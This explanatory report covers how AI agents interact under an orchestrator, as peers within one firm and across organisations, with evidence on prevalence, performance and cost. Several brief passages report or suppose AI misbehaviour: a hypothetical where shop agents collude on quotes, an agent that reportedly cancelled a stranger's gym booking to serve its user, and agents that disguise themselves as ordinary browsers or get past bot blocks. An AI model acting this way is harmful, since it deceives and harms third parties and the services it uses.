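# Risks from interacting AI agents under an orchestrator, within one organisation and across organisations

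## What are the three ways in which AI agents interact?

AI agents are programs that use a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Companies use them to write code, process documents and answer customers. Agents also increasingly interact with each other. One agent may assign work to several others, agents from different departments may work on the same records, or a company's agent may bargain with a supplier's. These interactions can go wrong even when every agent does its job as intended, and who can notice and stop the problem varies from case to case.

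### Agents and the links between them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research organisation Gradient Institute for the Australian government, defines an agent as a language model working in a loop. The model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through its tools (such as a web search, a database or a payment system), observes the outcome, and plans again. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions and the results back into text. A program that uses one prompt to summarise each incoming email and another to translate the summary is not an agent, because the programmer has fixed the steps. An agent can choose some of its steps. For example, if a search finds nothing, it can try a different search or ask the customer.

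An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. One principal can run many copies of the same agent. Each copy works from its own context, which is the text available to the model at that moment, so two copies can have different information about the same case.

A link is anything through which one agent affects another. The simplest is a message, such as a question or an offer. In a *handoff*, one agent passes a task, a result or a piece of information to another, which builds on it. Agents can also affect each other without messages through a *shared environment*: the files, records, code, markets or networks in which they all act. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has all three kinds of link when it runs as a team. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, Anthropic's documentation for this experimental feature, describes a mailbox file for each agent and a task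 list shared by the team. An agent that has finished a task can claim the next free one, which changes what the other agents can do next even though no one has sent them a message. The software uses file locking to prevent two agents from claiming the same task at once.

Two or more agents form a *multi-agent system* once they can affect each other's actions or knowledge. Twenty agents that each summarise an unrelated document for a different employee are not such a system, but they start to become one when they save their summaries in a folder that the others read. A multi-agent system can form without anyone planning it. Reid and colleagues mention office agents that serve different employees and encounter each other in shared documents, calendars and code.

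### An insurer and a damaged car

A fictional insurer can illustrate all three configurations. A driver hits a bollard and sends in a claim with photographs of a dented door. The insurer passes the claim to an *orchestrator*, an agent that splits a task among other agents, called *sub-agents*, and combines their results. One sub-agent reads the policy to see what it covers, another estimates the damage from the photographs, and a third compares the driver's account with the accident report. The orchestrator then combines their answers into a proposed payment.

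Allianz has built something close to this. Its *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* gives the example of a customer in Adelaide who lost A$250 worth of food in a power cut. A planner agent starts the work. Other agents check the policy, confirm that there was a storm, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payout, which goes back to the planner. A cyber agent monitors data security throughout, and an audit agent reviews the process.

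The invented insurer also runs three agents that keep running after a claim closes. The claims department's agent tries to settle valid claims quickly, and the fraud department's agent delays suspicious ones. A customer-retention agent tries to keep policyholders from leaving and may offer them small credits. These are *peer agents*, meaning agents that interact with no agent in charge of them all. They interact mostly through the customer's record, where a fraud warning from one agent changes what the other two do.

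The insurer's purchasing agent then negotiates the price and date of the car's repair with a repair shop's agent. Each side is the other's *counterparty*. Both want the car repaired, but the insurer wants to pay less and the shop wants to earn more.

### Four tests

Four questions tell these configurations apart.

| | Agents under an orchestrator | Peer agents within one organisation | Agents of different organisations |
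|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goals? | The organisation sets the overall goal, and the orchestrator sets each sub-agent's part | Usually each department, for its own agent | Each principal, for its own agent |
| Who can inspect every agent? | The organisation | The organisation, if it brings its departments' records together | Normally nobody |
| Who can stop every agent? | The organisation | The organisation, though perhaps no single department | Normally nobody |
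| Do the principals' interests agree? | Yes, since there is one principal | On paper, though departments may pull apart | In part |

The goals differ in who sets them and when. A department writes its agent's instructions in advance, so a manager can read them before the agent starts. An orchestrator writes its sub-agents' instructions during the run. In Claude Code, the model decides by default how many teammates a job needs, and the software does not ask the user to confirm each launch. A person sets the overall goal, but possibly nobody reads the sub-agents' instructions.

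Agents are easiest to inspect when one orchestrator hands out the work and collects the results. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), a survey of how agent systems fit together, rates hierarchical supervision as the pattern best suited to existing oversight, because it concentrates responsibility, and rates peer collaboration as harder to audit. This is a judgement about design without measurements to support it, but it seems to fit the insurer's case, where someone may have to read three departments' logs to find out why a claim stalled. Between organisations, inspection is partly limited on purpose. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* explains that A2A, a common standard for communication between agents, treats each agent as opaque, so that agents can work together without revealing their memory, internal logic or tools. IBM lists this as a benefit,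 and it is one for the repair shop, which would not want the insurer to read the lowest price its agent may accept.

People can stop an agent, but an orchestrator may not be able to. In Claude Code, a user can stop a teammate agent by pressing a key, while the lead agent can only send a shutdown request, which the teammate may reject with an explanation. People have less control when the agents belong to different organisations. The insurer can end the negotiation by switching off its own agent, but the shop's agent keeps running. The insurer also cannot cancel a repair order by itself once its agent has placed it. Reid and colleagues count this among the conditions that make dealings between organisations riskier.

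Agents within one organisation do not necessarily share the same interests. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents in company workflows, starts from the observation that such agents hold roles with different goals, authority, access and information. In one of its examples, a support agent and a retention agent work towards different targets for the same company. Both pay the same customer compensation within their own limits, but the two payments together exceed the company's cap.

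"Agents within one organisation" is more useful as a term for peer agents with no common orchestrator. An orchestrator usually works inside one organisation too, so a broader meaning could cover both of the table's first two columns. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Gradient Institute report, gives reasons for keeping the two apart. Under an orchestrator, the sub-agents generally do not see the full task, so a poor division of the work damages everything that follows. Peers have no such central point, and the report describes two ways of arranging them. In a "collaborative swarm", the agents share one problem and discuss it intensively, as when several specialists jointly look for the cause of a breakdown. In a "distributed autonomous task force", each agent has its own lasting job, much like the insurer's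 departmental agents, and may not know at the outset which other agents exist. The report rates exposure to mixed motives, where agents pursue partly competing aims, as high only for the task force. A swarm therefore lacks a central orchestrator, as a task force does, but is less exposed to competing aims.

### Mixed cases

Many systems do not fit one column, so it helps to apply the tests to each pair of linked agents rather than to the whole system.

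Suppose the insurer's orchestrator sends the photographs to a damage-assessment agent that another company runs. Salesforce's *agent2agent protocol*, a guide to the same standard, describes such an arrangement, in which an orchestrator delegates work to a remote agent whose internal logic stays opaque. This has the structure of an orchestrator with a sub-agent, and the orchestrator sets the task. But the insurer cannot read the assessment agent's working or shut the agent down, and the agent's owner has its own business interests. By three of the four tests, this link therefore runs between organisations, unlike the links to the insurer's own sub-agents.

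Buying technology from outside does not always have this effect. When an AI vendor runs the model, or even the agent, Reid and colleagues treat the customer and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent. This arrangement differs only slightly from the outside damage assessor, in that the insurer sets the agent's objectives and permissions and oversees its work instead of only sending it jobs.

A company can also end up in a different configuration without choosing to. If the driver lets a personal AI agent fill in the claim form, the insurer's agents are dealing with another principal's agent, perhaps without any sign of it. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may wrongly class such a system as internal because they built it for human customers.

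Agents in a Claude Code team work partly under an orchestrator and partly as peers. The lead agent divides the work and combines the findings, but teammates also message each other directly and can pick up tasks unasked, so one can pass a mistaken finding to another without going through the lead. The arrangement can also change partway through, because when the team feature is on, a sub-agent starts as a teammate whenever the model gives it a name. Anthropic notes that a team can form without the user asking for one.

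### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues divide the field differently in their 2026 report, into three tiers based on the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys all the agents and sets their rules. Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents into a shared setting and accept a common framework, which consists of an agreement and shared technical systems such as message formats and identity checks. A flight from Sydney to Singapore is comparable. It involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but is routine because an international body sets shared rules. In *open environments*, such as the public internet, no central authority governs the agents. An agent's owner there distrusts counterparties by default and must verify and contain each interaction.

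The insurer's orchestrator and its departmental agents both broadly fall under singular governance. A repair shop that belongs to the insurer's approved network and has a standing contract falls under federated governance. A shop whose agent the insurer's agent found through a web search belongs to the open environment. The tiers therefore show a difference between the two shops that the four tests do not. The insurer cannot inspect either shop's agent, but it has a contract with the first shop, and the available controls depend heavily on that.

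The tiers do not separate agents working under an orchestrator from agents interacting as peers, a distinction the same institute had drawn a year earlier. An insurer that classified problems only by tier would put a sub-agent that misreads a policy in the same group as two departments whose agents work against each other.

The boundary of the singular tier is also not quite firm. For federated governance, Reid and colleagues widen "organisation" to mean any unit with governing authority, down to a division or a team, and their examples include agents that cross internal boundaries. If the insurer's fraud and retention departments each govern their own agent, the pair could count as federated. Claims systems appear in both tiers. Reid and colleagues use an internal claims pipeline as their example of a system under one organisation's control, but they list Allianz's Nemo, the claims system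 with the planner agent, under federated governance, in a group of services to which trusted customers or their AI browsers connect. The two placements are compatible because one company governs the links inside the pipeline, while no single party governs both ends of the connection to a customer's browser.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies failures, unlike the tiers, which classify deployments. It first groups failures by whether we want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' objectives are identical, mixed or opposed.

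*Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same objective, as when two of the insurer's sub-agents each book an inspection of the same car. *Conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives overlap only in part. The definition is broad and covers any outcome between such agents that could be improved for one party without making another worse off. If the insurer's agent and the shop's agent haggle for two weeks over £100 while the insurer pays for a hire car and the shop's repair bay stands empty, that is conflict, even though no one has behaved aggressively. *Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, as when the agents of several repair shops together keep their quotes high at the insurer's expense.

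Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two driving models, both versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time. They trained one to move right for emergency vehicles, following American rules, and the other to move left, following Indian rules. In 40 simulated scenes, the trained models failed to clear a path 31 times, while models without this training failed twice. Because the experimenters deliberately gave the models conflicting rules, the failure rate doesn't indicate how often such conflicts occur in practice. The experiment shows that two agents can block an emergency vehicle even when each follows a sound rule.

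Of the three divisions, this one is the most helpful for judging which problems better models will solve. According to the paper, miscoordination should become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. The paper does not predict the same for conflict and collusion, which may get worse as systems become more capable, because those problems come from the agents' objectives. This is some reason to worry more about the repair shop than about the sub-agents, at least in the long run.

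However, the classification does not depend on who could have inspected or stopped the agents, and it does not cover plain mistakes. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that many failures come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability rather than from competent pursuit of their objectives. They discuss these failures separately, under seven "risk factors" that include the spread of errors through networks and attacks on agents.

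Some cases are also hard to classify. In the example from Ma and colleagues, the support agent and the retention agent together exceed the compensation cap. This looks like conflict if each was pursuing its own department's target, and like miscoordination if neither had checked what the other had paid. The payment record is enough to show that the agents broke the cap, but classifying the failure requires a judgement about what they were pursuing.

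## How common are interacting agents in organisations?

Many organisations run several agents, but as of mid-2026 few had connected them on purpose. The most direct evidence comes from Reid and colleagues, who consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents. Larger studies mostly count companies that use AI or agents, without distinguishing those that use one agent from those that use several.

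### What practitioners reported

The companies in these consultations mostly used agents in two ways. Some gave their staff agents that write code, research a question or organise bookings, where a person or a test program can check the result. Others used narrowly limited agents with customers, for example to extract information from submitted documents or answer questions from a handbook. Among the agents for staff, Reid and colleagues found that coordination by design was "rare". They had not yet seen an organisation link agents from different business functions through an explicit protocol. The invented insurer would be doing this if its claims agent could send its fraud agent a question about a suspicious photograph.

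Coding tools were one exception, because they start worker agents that handle parts of a job in parallel. Some customer-service systems were another. In these, a router agent reads a query and passes it to a specialist agent, usually with the whole original text, and often only one agent is active at a time. At the insurer, a first agent would recognise a message as a motor claim, pass it on with the photographs, and stop. This is a multi-agent system, but Reid and colleagues see little room for misunderstanding in it.

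The word "rare" applies only to planned coordination. Reid and colleagues did not estimate how often different employees' agents interact by accident through shared files.

Their sample was also small. They thank ten people for the consultations and call the result a snapshot of a rapidly moving field. Even if ten randomly chosen organisations all reported having no connected agents, the true share could still be 26%, because at that rate about one such sample in twenty would contain none. These ten people were not a random sample, and several of their industries, such as insurance and finance, have regulatory reasons to be cautious. The consultations are good evidence that connected agents were not yet normal, but they don't show whether 2% or 20% of organisations had them.

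### How the definition changes the count

Estimates also differ because people count different things. The table applies four possible definitions to three systems that the insurer might run.

| What counts as multi-agent? | A router agent that hands claims to a specialist agent | Three departments' agents that share a customer record | One agent that uses two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company runs two or more agents | Yes | Yes | No |
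| The system uses two or more models | Only if the agents' models differ | Only if the agents' models differ | Yes |
| One agent can affect another | Yes | Yes | No |
| Several agents exchange messages while they work | No | No | No |

Under the first definition, a company qualifies if two employees each use a coding agent, even if the agents never work on the same file. Under the last, the insurer has no multi-agent system, although its fraud agent can delay a payment that its claims agent is trying to make. The third definition is the relevant one for risk, but it is hard to use in a survey because a manager may know how many agents the company has bought without knowing which of them write to the same records.

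### Studies of agents in use

The most detailed study of working agents is *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, then focused on 86 systems that were in use or in a final pilot. Several of their figures are relevant to how many agents interact, but none measures it.

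Of 67 systems, 62 (92.5%) mainly served people and five (7.5%) mainly served other software. "Other software" includes ordinary programs as well as agents, so at most five systems mainly served other agents. This suggests that interactions between separately built agents were uncommon. The figures don't show how common orchestrators were, because a system with ten sub-agents still counts as serving people if a person reads the final answer.

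The survey also found that 59% of systems used more than one model, but only 22 respondents answered that question, and the figure doesn't measure how many systems used more than one agent. In the interviews, teams sent simple subtasks to a cheaper model, added a speech model to a language model, or kept an old model running because a new one would have broken their software. A single agent can use several models in all of these ways, and an orchestrator and its sub-agents can all run on the same model.

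In 16 of the 20 cases studied through interviews, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One system processed insurance claims by looking up the coverage, reviewing whether the treatment was medically necessary, and then identifying risks, always in that order. Pan and colleagues describe a single agent that completes each stage with some freedom. The invented insurer divides similar work among three sub-agents. A vendor could plausibly market either design as a "team" of agents.

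The sample probably leans towards advanced users, because Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks, meetings for agent developers and an online course. They advise against treating their numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence. If even these teams preferred fixed sequences, companies with less experience of agents were probably not running more ambitious systems in 2025. But the data are more than a year old, and agents have improved a great deal since.

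By the end of 2025, makers had equipped agents to use tools far more often than to communicate with other agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agent products as they stood on 31 December 2025. Twenty supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting an agent to tools and data, while only six supported A2A, the standard for communication between agents. All six were among the 13 products for business workflows, nearly half of that group.

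Support for a standard is a poor measure of use, though. A company may buy a product that supports A2A and never turn A2A on. Agents can also interact without A2A, for example when one calls another as if it were a tool, or when both edit the same file. The index also leaves out agents for a single specialised field and systems that companies build for their own use, such as an insurer's in-house claims system.

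### Business surveys

Official surveys have much larger samples but ask broader questions. For *AI Adoption Research*, the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned telephone interviews with 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. The survey found that 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses. The 7% represents around 45 of the 645 AI adopters surveyed. The interviewers did not ask whether these businesses' agents interacted, and 45 answers would have been too few for a reliable estimate. At each business, they spoke to the person in charge of technology, who may not know what other staff use without permission.

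A survey by the consultancy McKinsey, conducted within months of DSIT's, gives a very different impression. According to Staufer and colleagues, 62% of respondents from 1,993 companies said in June and July 2025 that their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. The two surveys do not necessarily conflict, because a multinational running one trial in one department counts towards McKinsey's 62%, while DSIT weighted its results to represent British businesses, most of which are small. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, and Staufer and colleagues warn that such industry estimates are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

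Even for the simpler question of who uses AI at all, American estimates depend heavily on the method. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared surveys from late 2025 whose estimates ranged from 18% to 78%. The lower figure is the share of firms, while the higher one, from a different survey, weights each firm by its number of employees. Weighting explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a single Census Bureau survey with about 117,000 responses and found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, or 32% when weighted by employment. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the questions and in who answered them.

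The Census survey breaks AI use down by business function and task, and its published results do not count agents. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) breaks it down by technology, but has no category for agents. In June 2026, 18% of businesses with ten or more employees used large language models, and 6% used machine learning to process images. The ONS would count a firm with an orchestrator and twenty sub-agents as a user of language models, the same as a firm where one employee drafts emails with ChatGPT.

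Financial firms report much heavier use. Bryan Zhang, who directs the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, says in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* that agentic systems "have crossed into the mainstream" of the industry. The centre's survey had 628 respondents. *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that 146 of them were AI vendors and 130 were central banks or other regulators. Vendors have an interest in describing agents as established, and finance was already ahead of most industries. Respondents may also have used the word "agentic" loosely. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) notes that 53% of industry respondents spent less than $100,000 a year on AI but reported high maturity in generative and agentic AI. That budget could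 pay for subscriptions to ready-made agents, but probably not for a large custom system of connected agents.

### Where agents already work together

In some places, large groups of agents work together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, and another in which they had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game over 12 hours. It also describes a simpler method that the company uses to scan open-source software, in which many agents each work alone on separate pieces of code. Only the agents on the forum can affect each other, so the number of agents in a system doesn't show whether they interact.

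Anthropic's researchers conclude that "true multiagent systems are still in their infancy". They say agents cooperate well when one treats another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but much less well as lasting peers with their own goals. This assessment deserves some weight because Anthropic sells agents and has little commercial reason to understate what they can do together. The company also expects real-world interactions between agents to increase sharply soon, but this is a forecast, and it fits the company's commercial interests better.

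Outside the laboratories, orchestrators reach most users through ordinary software such as Claude Code, which can form a team of agents without being asked. Staufer and colleagues recorded almost 350,000 searches for Claude Code in its busiest month of 2025. This figure counts searches rather than users, and many sessions involve a single agent, but it shows that a tool with this ability had a wide audience. A consultation with managers could easily miss such use, because they would think of it as buying a coding assistant.

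Business platforms offer orchestrators too. Reid and colleagues list one from the software company ServiceNow that coordinates specialised agents across departments, though they had yet to see organisations connect agents in this way through explicit protocols. This is probably because such products were on sale before many customers had put them to full use. Allianz's claims system shows that at least one large insurer has gone further. Agent Community's *Agents Cross the Trust Line* (2026), a newsletter for people who build agents, calls a supervisor with workers the emerging default for multi-agent systems. If that is right, builders who want several agents usually choose an orchestrator, but we still don't know how many builders want several agents.

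There is less evidence about peer agents. In one Anthropic experiment, three agents received incompatible instructions for the same piece of software. Anthropic modelled the experiment on behaviour it had observed in real deployment, so peers with conflicting tasks have interacted outside the laboratory at least once, but Anthropic does not say how often this happens. Employees whose work such a conflict disrupted would probably notice it first, and they might well report it as a software fault.

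### Planned dealings between organisations

Agents can already buy things. Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, seven are advertised for work such as filling in forms, ordering and booking. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent can operate a shop's website on a user's behalf, and it asks the user for approval at checkout. In most such purchases, the shop probably uses an ordinary website rather than an agent of its own, so a count of agent payments would overstate how often agents deal with each other.

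The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* calls agentic payments an "emerging" use and discusses what they could do for transactions. It also says the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England are preparing a new survey of AI in finance to update figures published in 2024.

Automation in supplier negotiations has also been one-sided. In 2021 the retailer Walmart began to negotiate terms with some of its suppliers through a chatbot from the company Pactum, while people negotiated for the suppliers. This is an important precedent for the insurer's purchasing agent. If a supplier automated its side too, two agents would be negotiating with each other, without any change by Walmart.

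Australia's National AI Centre also expects agents to interact through purchasing. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) illustrates the risk with a hypothetical example in which a business's agent places a purchase order with a supplier's agent. It does not name a company that does this.

### Unplanned interaction

A company can end up dealing with other people's agents without connecting its systems to them. Suppose an insurer has a claims agent that chats with drivers on its website, and its developers have tested it only with people. A driver could leave a claim to a personal agent, which would read the claims agent's questions, answer them from the driver's emails and photographs, and ask for more if the offer is low.

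The same can happen with a supplier. The insurer's purchasing agent may exchange emails with a clerk at the repair shop for a year before the shop puts an agent in charge of the inbox. Reid and colleagues point out that the system can then fail in ways typical of dealings between organisations.

They report that consumers' agents are starting to use companies' services, and mention OpenClaw and Hermes, which pursue open-ended requests with a lot of freedom. A company's risk department can delay a project for months, while a consumer can install such an agent in an evening without asking anyone. A company that has decided against connected agents may therefore first encounter them through its customers.

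The company may also be unable to tell whether it is dealing with an agent. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 products and, for 21 of them, found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Six products identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser and connect from home or local internet addresses, so their visits look like a person's. Only seven publish stable identifying details that a website could check, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. Browser Use advertises that it gets past systems meant to block bots.

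Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity, an AI search company, because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant working for a user is like a human assistant and need not follow website rules written for automated crawlers. The dispute shows that agents were already visiting a major shop without its consent in 2025, but not how often they met other agents there.

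A reported incident in Australia illustrates the same difference. According to Agent Community, an OpenClaw agent cancelled a stranger's gym booking because that was the shortest way to get what its user wanted. The newsletter is a weak source, and its short account mentions no agent on the gym's side. If the gym used ordinary booking software, this was one agent misusing a system built for people. If an agent had handled the gym's bookings, the same request would have started an interaction between two agents with different principals.

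Any company that tries to count these encounters will probably undercount them, because it will mainly find agents that identify themselves. The surveys described above would also miss these encounters, because they cover which technology businesses use but not who or what is using their services.

### The position in December 2026

*Agents under an orchestrator* are probably common in software development, where standard tools create them, and uncommon in most other work. There is fairly good evidence that this was true in mid-2026, but it could change quickly. A supplier can add sub-agents to an existing product with an update, which gives its customers a multi-agent system without a new purchase or project.

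*Peer agents within one organisation* are rarely set up deliberately. Agents probably come into contact by accident much more often, through shared files and records, at least in companies where many employees have agents that can edit as well as read. This is an inference from how the tools work, and there are no good figures for how often such contact happens.

*Agents of different organisations* seldom deal with each other under a prior agreement. The standards and some of the products for this exist, but in the best-known cases of automated buying and bargaining, only one side uses an agent. Unplanned encounters between agents have very likely begun, and an ordinary business with a customer-service agent may first meet an agent it does not control in this way. The number of such encounters is unknown, and the companies involved often cannot find out.

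## Why might organisations prefer single agents?

Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes AI work up to mid-2026 as "single-player", meaning one person worked with one agent. Some of this is habit, but organisations may also have good reasons to stay with single agents. A team of agents may do the work worse, cost more, or be rejected by the risk department. Companies may also lack the shared systems their agents would need to deal with each other. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others, and they apply to different configurations of agents.

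### Performance depends on the task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when a team does better than one agent. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that worked independently and had their answers joined at the end without comparison, agents under an orchestrator, agents that debated as peers, and agents with both an orchestrator and some direct messages to each other. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. All arrangements had the same tools and roughly the same total budget, so the members of a team had to share what a single agent could use alone.

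| Test | Kind of task | Single agent's success rate | Best team (relative change) | Worst team (relative change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Junior analyst's research | 34.9% | +80.8% (orchestrator) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (peers) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% (peers) | −11% (independent) |
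| Terminal-Bench | System administration | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (orchestrator) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −2.1% (mixed) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Step-by-step planning in a game | 56.8% | −39.1% (mixed) | −70.0% (independent) |

Across all the tests, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%, or practically nothing. The average hides very large differences between tasks.

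The finance tasks divide well among several agents. To judge a merger, one agent can read the news about regulators while a second reads company filings and a third studies the effect on operations. A single agent searched for these one after another and did not search widely enough. In PlanCraft, which is based on the game Minecraft, dividing the work hurt performance. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. An orchestrator gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The extra messages used up budget that the agents needed for reasoning.

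The invented insurer has tasks of both kinds. Reading the policy, estimating the damage and checking the accident report can happen at the same time. Settling a disagreement with the driver has to happen step by step, because each message depends on the driver's last reply.

Kim and colleagues also estimated that, compared with a single agent, errors grew 17.2 times with independent agents, 7.8 times with debating peers, 5.1 times with the mixed arrangement and 4.4 times with an orchestrator. These factors estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced along the way. But teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. For example, independent agents failed 63% of tasks on average and single agents 53%. The order of the factors is plausible, since an orchestrator can catch a sub-agent's mistake before it reaches the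 final answer and nobody checked the independent agents' work. However, the factors did not reliably predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams.

Kim and colleagues' best-known rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent completes more than about 45% of the tasks. It is a useful rule of thumb and held for 15 of 16 pairs of model and test in software engineering and system administration. Workbench is an exception, since peers gained a little there despite a much higher starting point. Kim and colleagues call the rule their most robust finding, but the term that expresses it in their analysis does not pass their strictest statistical check, largely because six sets of tasks are too few. The result that does pass is that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better.

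### Did later studies agree?

Two studies from 2026 support the case for single agents, at least for answering questions. In one of them, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams equal budgets for thinking, and the single agents did as well or better on questions that require combining several facts. They explain this with a result from information theory. A message cannot contain more information about the answer than the material its sender had, and it often contains less. A single agent that makes full use of the material therefore has an advantage over agents that pass each other summaries.

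Anthropic found a large loss of this kind when it split the facts needed for a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. The groups chose correctly in about 85% of cases when they ran on Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, and in 17% to 36% of cases when they ran on the other models.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and compared their teams of agents with a model that answers once and with a model that answers several times and combines the answers, for example by majority vote. The team beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those its advantage disappeared against the combined answers. For example, in one of the reviewed studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. Five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, but a majority vote over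 the answers they gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time.

Debate can lower accuracy because agents give up right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the agents is right, one round changes that share by (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*, so the share falls whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, this threshold is 75%. After one round, a group that starts at 60% rises to 66%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 84%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives this under the simplifying assumption that the probabilities don't depend on how many other agents are right. Still, it gives one reason agents that do well alone may gain little from discussion.

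Voting works best for questions with one short answer. The insurer can ask a model five times whether a policy covers hail and take the majority answer, but it can't negotiate with a repair shop five times and do the same.

The strongest evidence against a general preference for single agents comes from a much larger task. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in 11 days. The agents had to prove 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of code, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the agents' shared platform. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The platform solved this by recording which statements depended on which others and which were ready to prove.

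In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with a newer model and 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers. The agents used an ordinary shared database instead of the special platform. They finished in 28.7 hours with a third of the output tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies measure and price a model's text. The researchers gave them a head start of 47 results proved in the first project and a sketch of the route, so the two runs do not show how much the larger team itself contributed.

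Kim and colleagues had warned that under a fixed token budget, each agent's share becomes too small beyond three or four agents. The Fermat team avoided this limit because it had far more tokens. Its agents produced about two million each, while each team in the earlier tests shared about 4,800 per task. A computer also checked every step of the proof, which kept one agent's false result out of another's work, but few business tasks can be checked this way.

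All of these results concern agents with a common goal. They can help the insurer decide whether to put sub-agents under an orchestrator, or whether to replace several peer agents with one. They are of little use for the insurer's dealings with the repair shop, because one agent cannot replace two that act for different principals.

### Costs, and a misleading comparison

Agents that work together spend part of their effort on coordination. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a single agent needed an average of 7.2 turns of reasoning per task, a team with an orchestrator needed 27.7, and a team with both an orchestrator and peer messages needed 44.3. Their fitted curve implies that doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number of turns, though they fitted it to averages from small teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in a set of programming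 tasks, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. However, total token use, which is what a company pays for, kept rising as more agents were added.

Anthropic's bug-finding experiment seems to contradict this. In it, 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview with a shared forum found 266 security flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents on the same model found 21 flaws using 6.5 million. The agents on the forum used about 100,000 tokens per flaw and the independent ones about 310,000, so cooperation appears to reduce the tokens needed per flaw by two thirds.

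But the two groups searched different code. Anthropic assigned the independent agents to particular places in the core directories of the 15 projects. The agents on the forum could look anywhere and went where they expected to find flaws most easily. About half of their 266 flaws were outside the core directories. When Anthropic counted only the flaws inside those directories, the two methods seemed comparable in tokens per flaw. The group with the forum also ran for much longer, so the difference between 266 and 21 partly reflects four times the spending.

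The forum may still have helped, since its agents built tools for themselves and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. To measure that benefit, Anthropic would have to give independent agents the same budget as the forum's agents and the same freedom to choose where to search. The searches had only 12 flaws in common, so a company using only the forum would have missed nine of the 21 flaws the independent agents found. For a company that wants to find as many flaws as possible, this small overlap may matter more than the cost.

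Token counts can also make single agents look inefficient. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), a study of agents for industrial maintenance, single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs. This was again because the tasks differed, and the single agents had received the type that needs the most tokens. The multi-agent runs took the longest.

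Ambitious projects with many agents are expensive. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports spending $20,000 on 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into computer instructions. Martin and colleagues report that the first Fermat project used roughly six billion output tokens.

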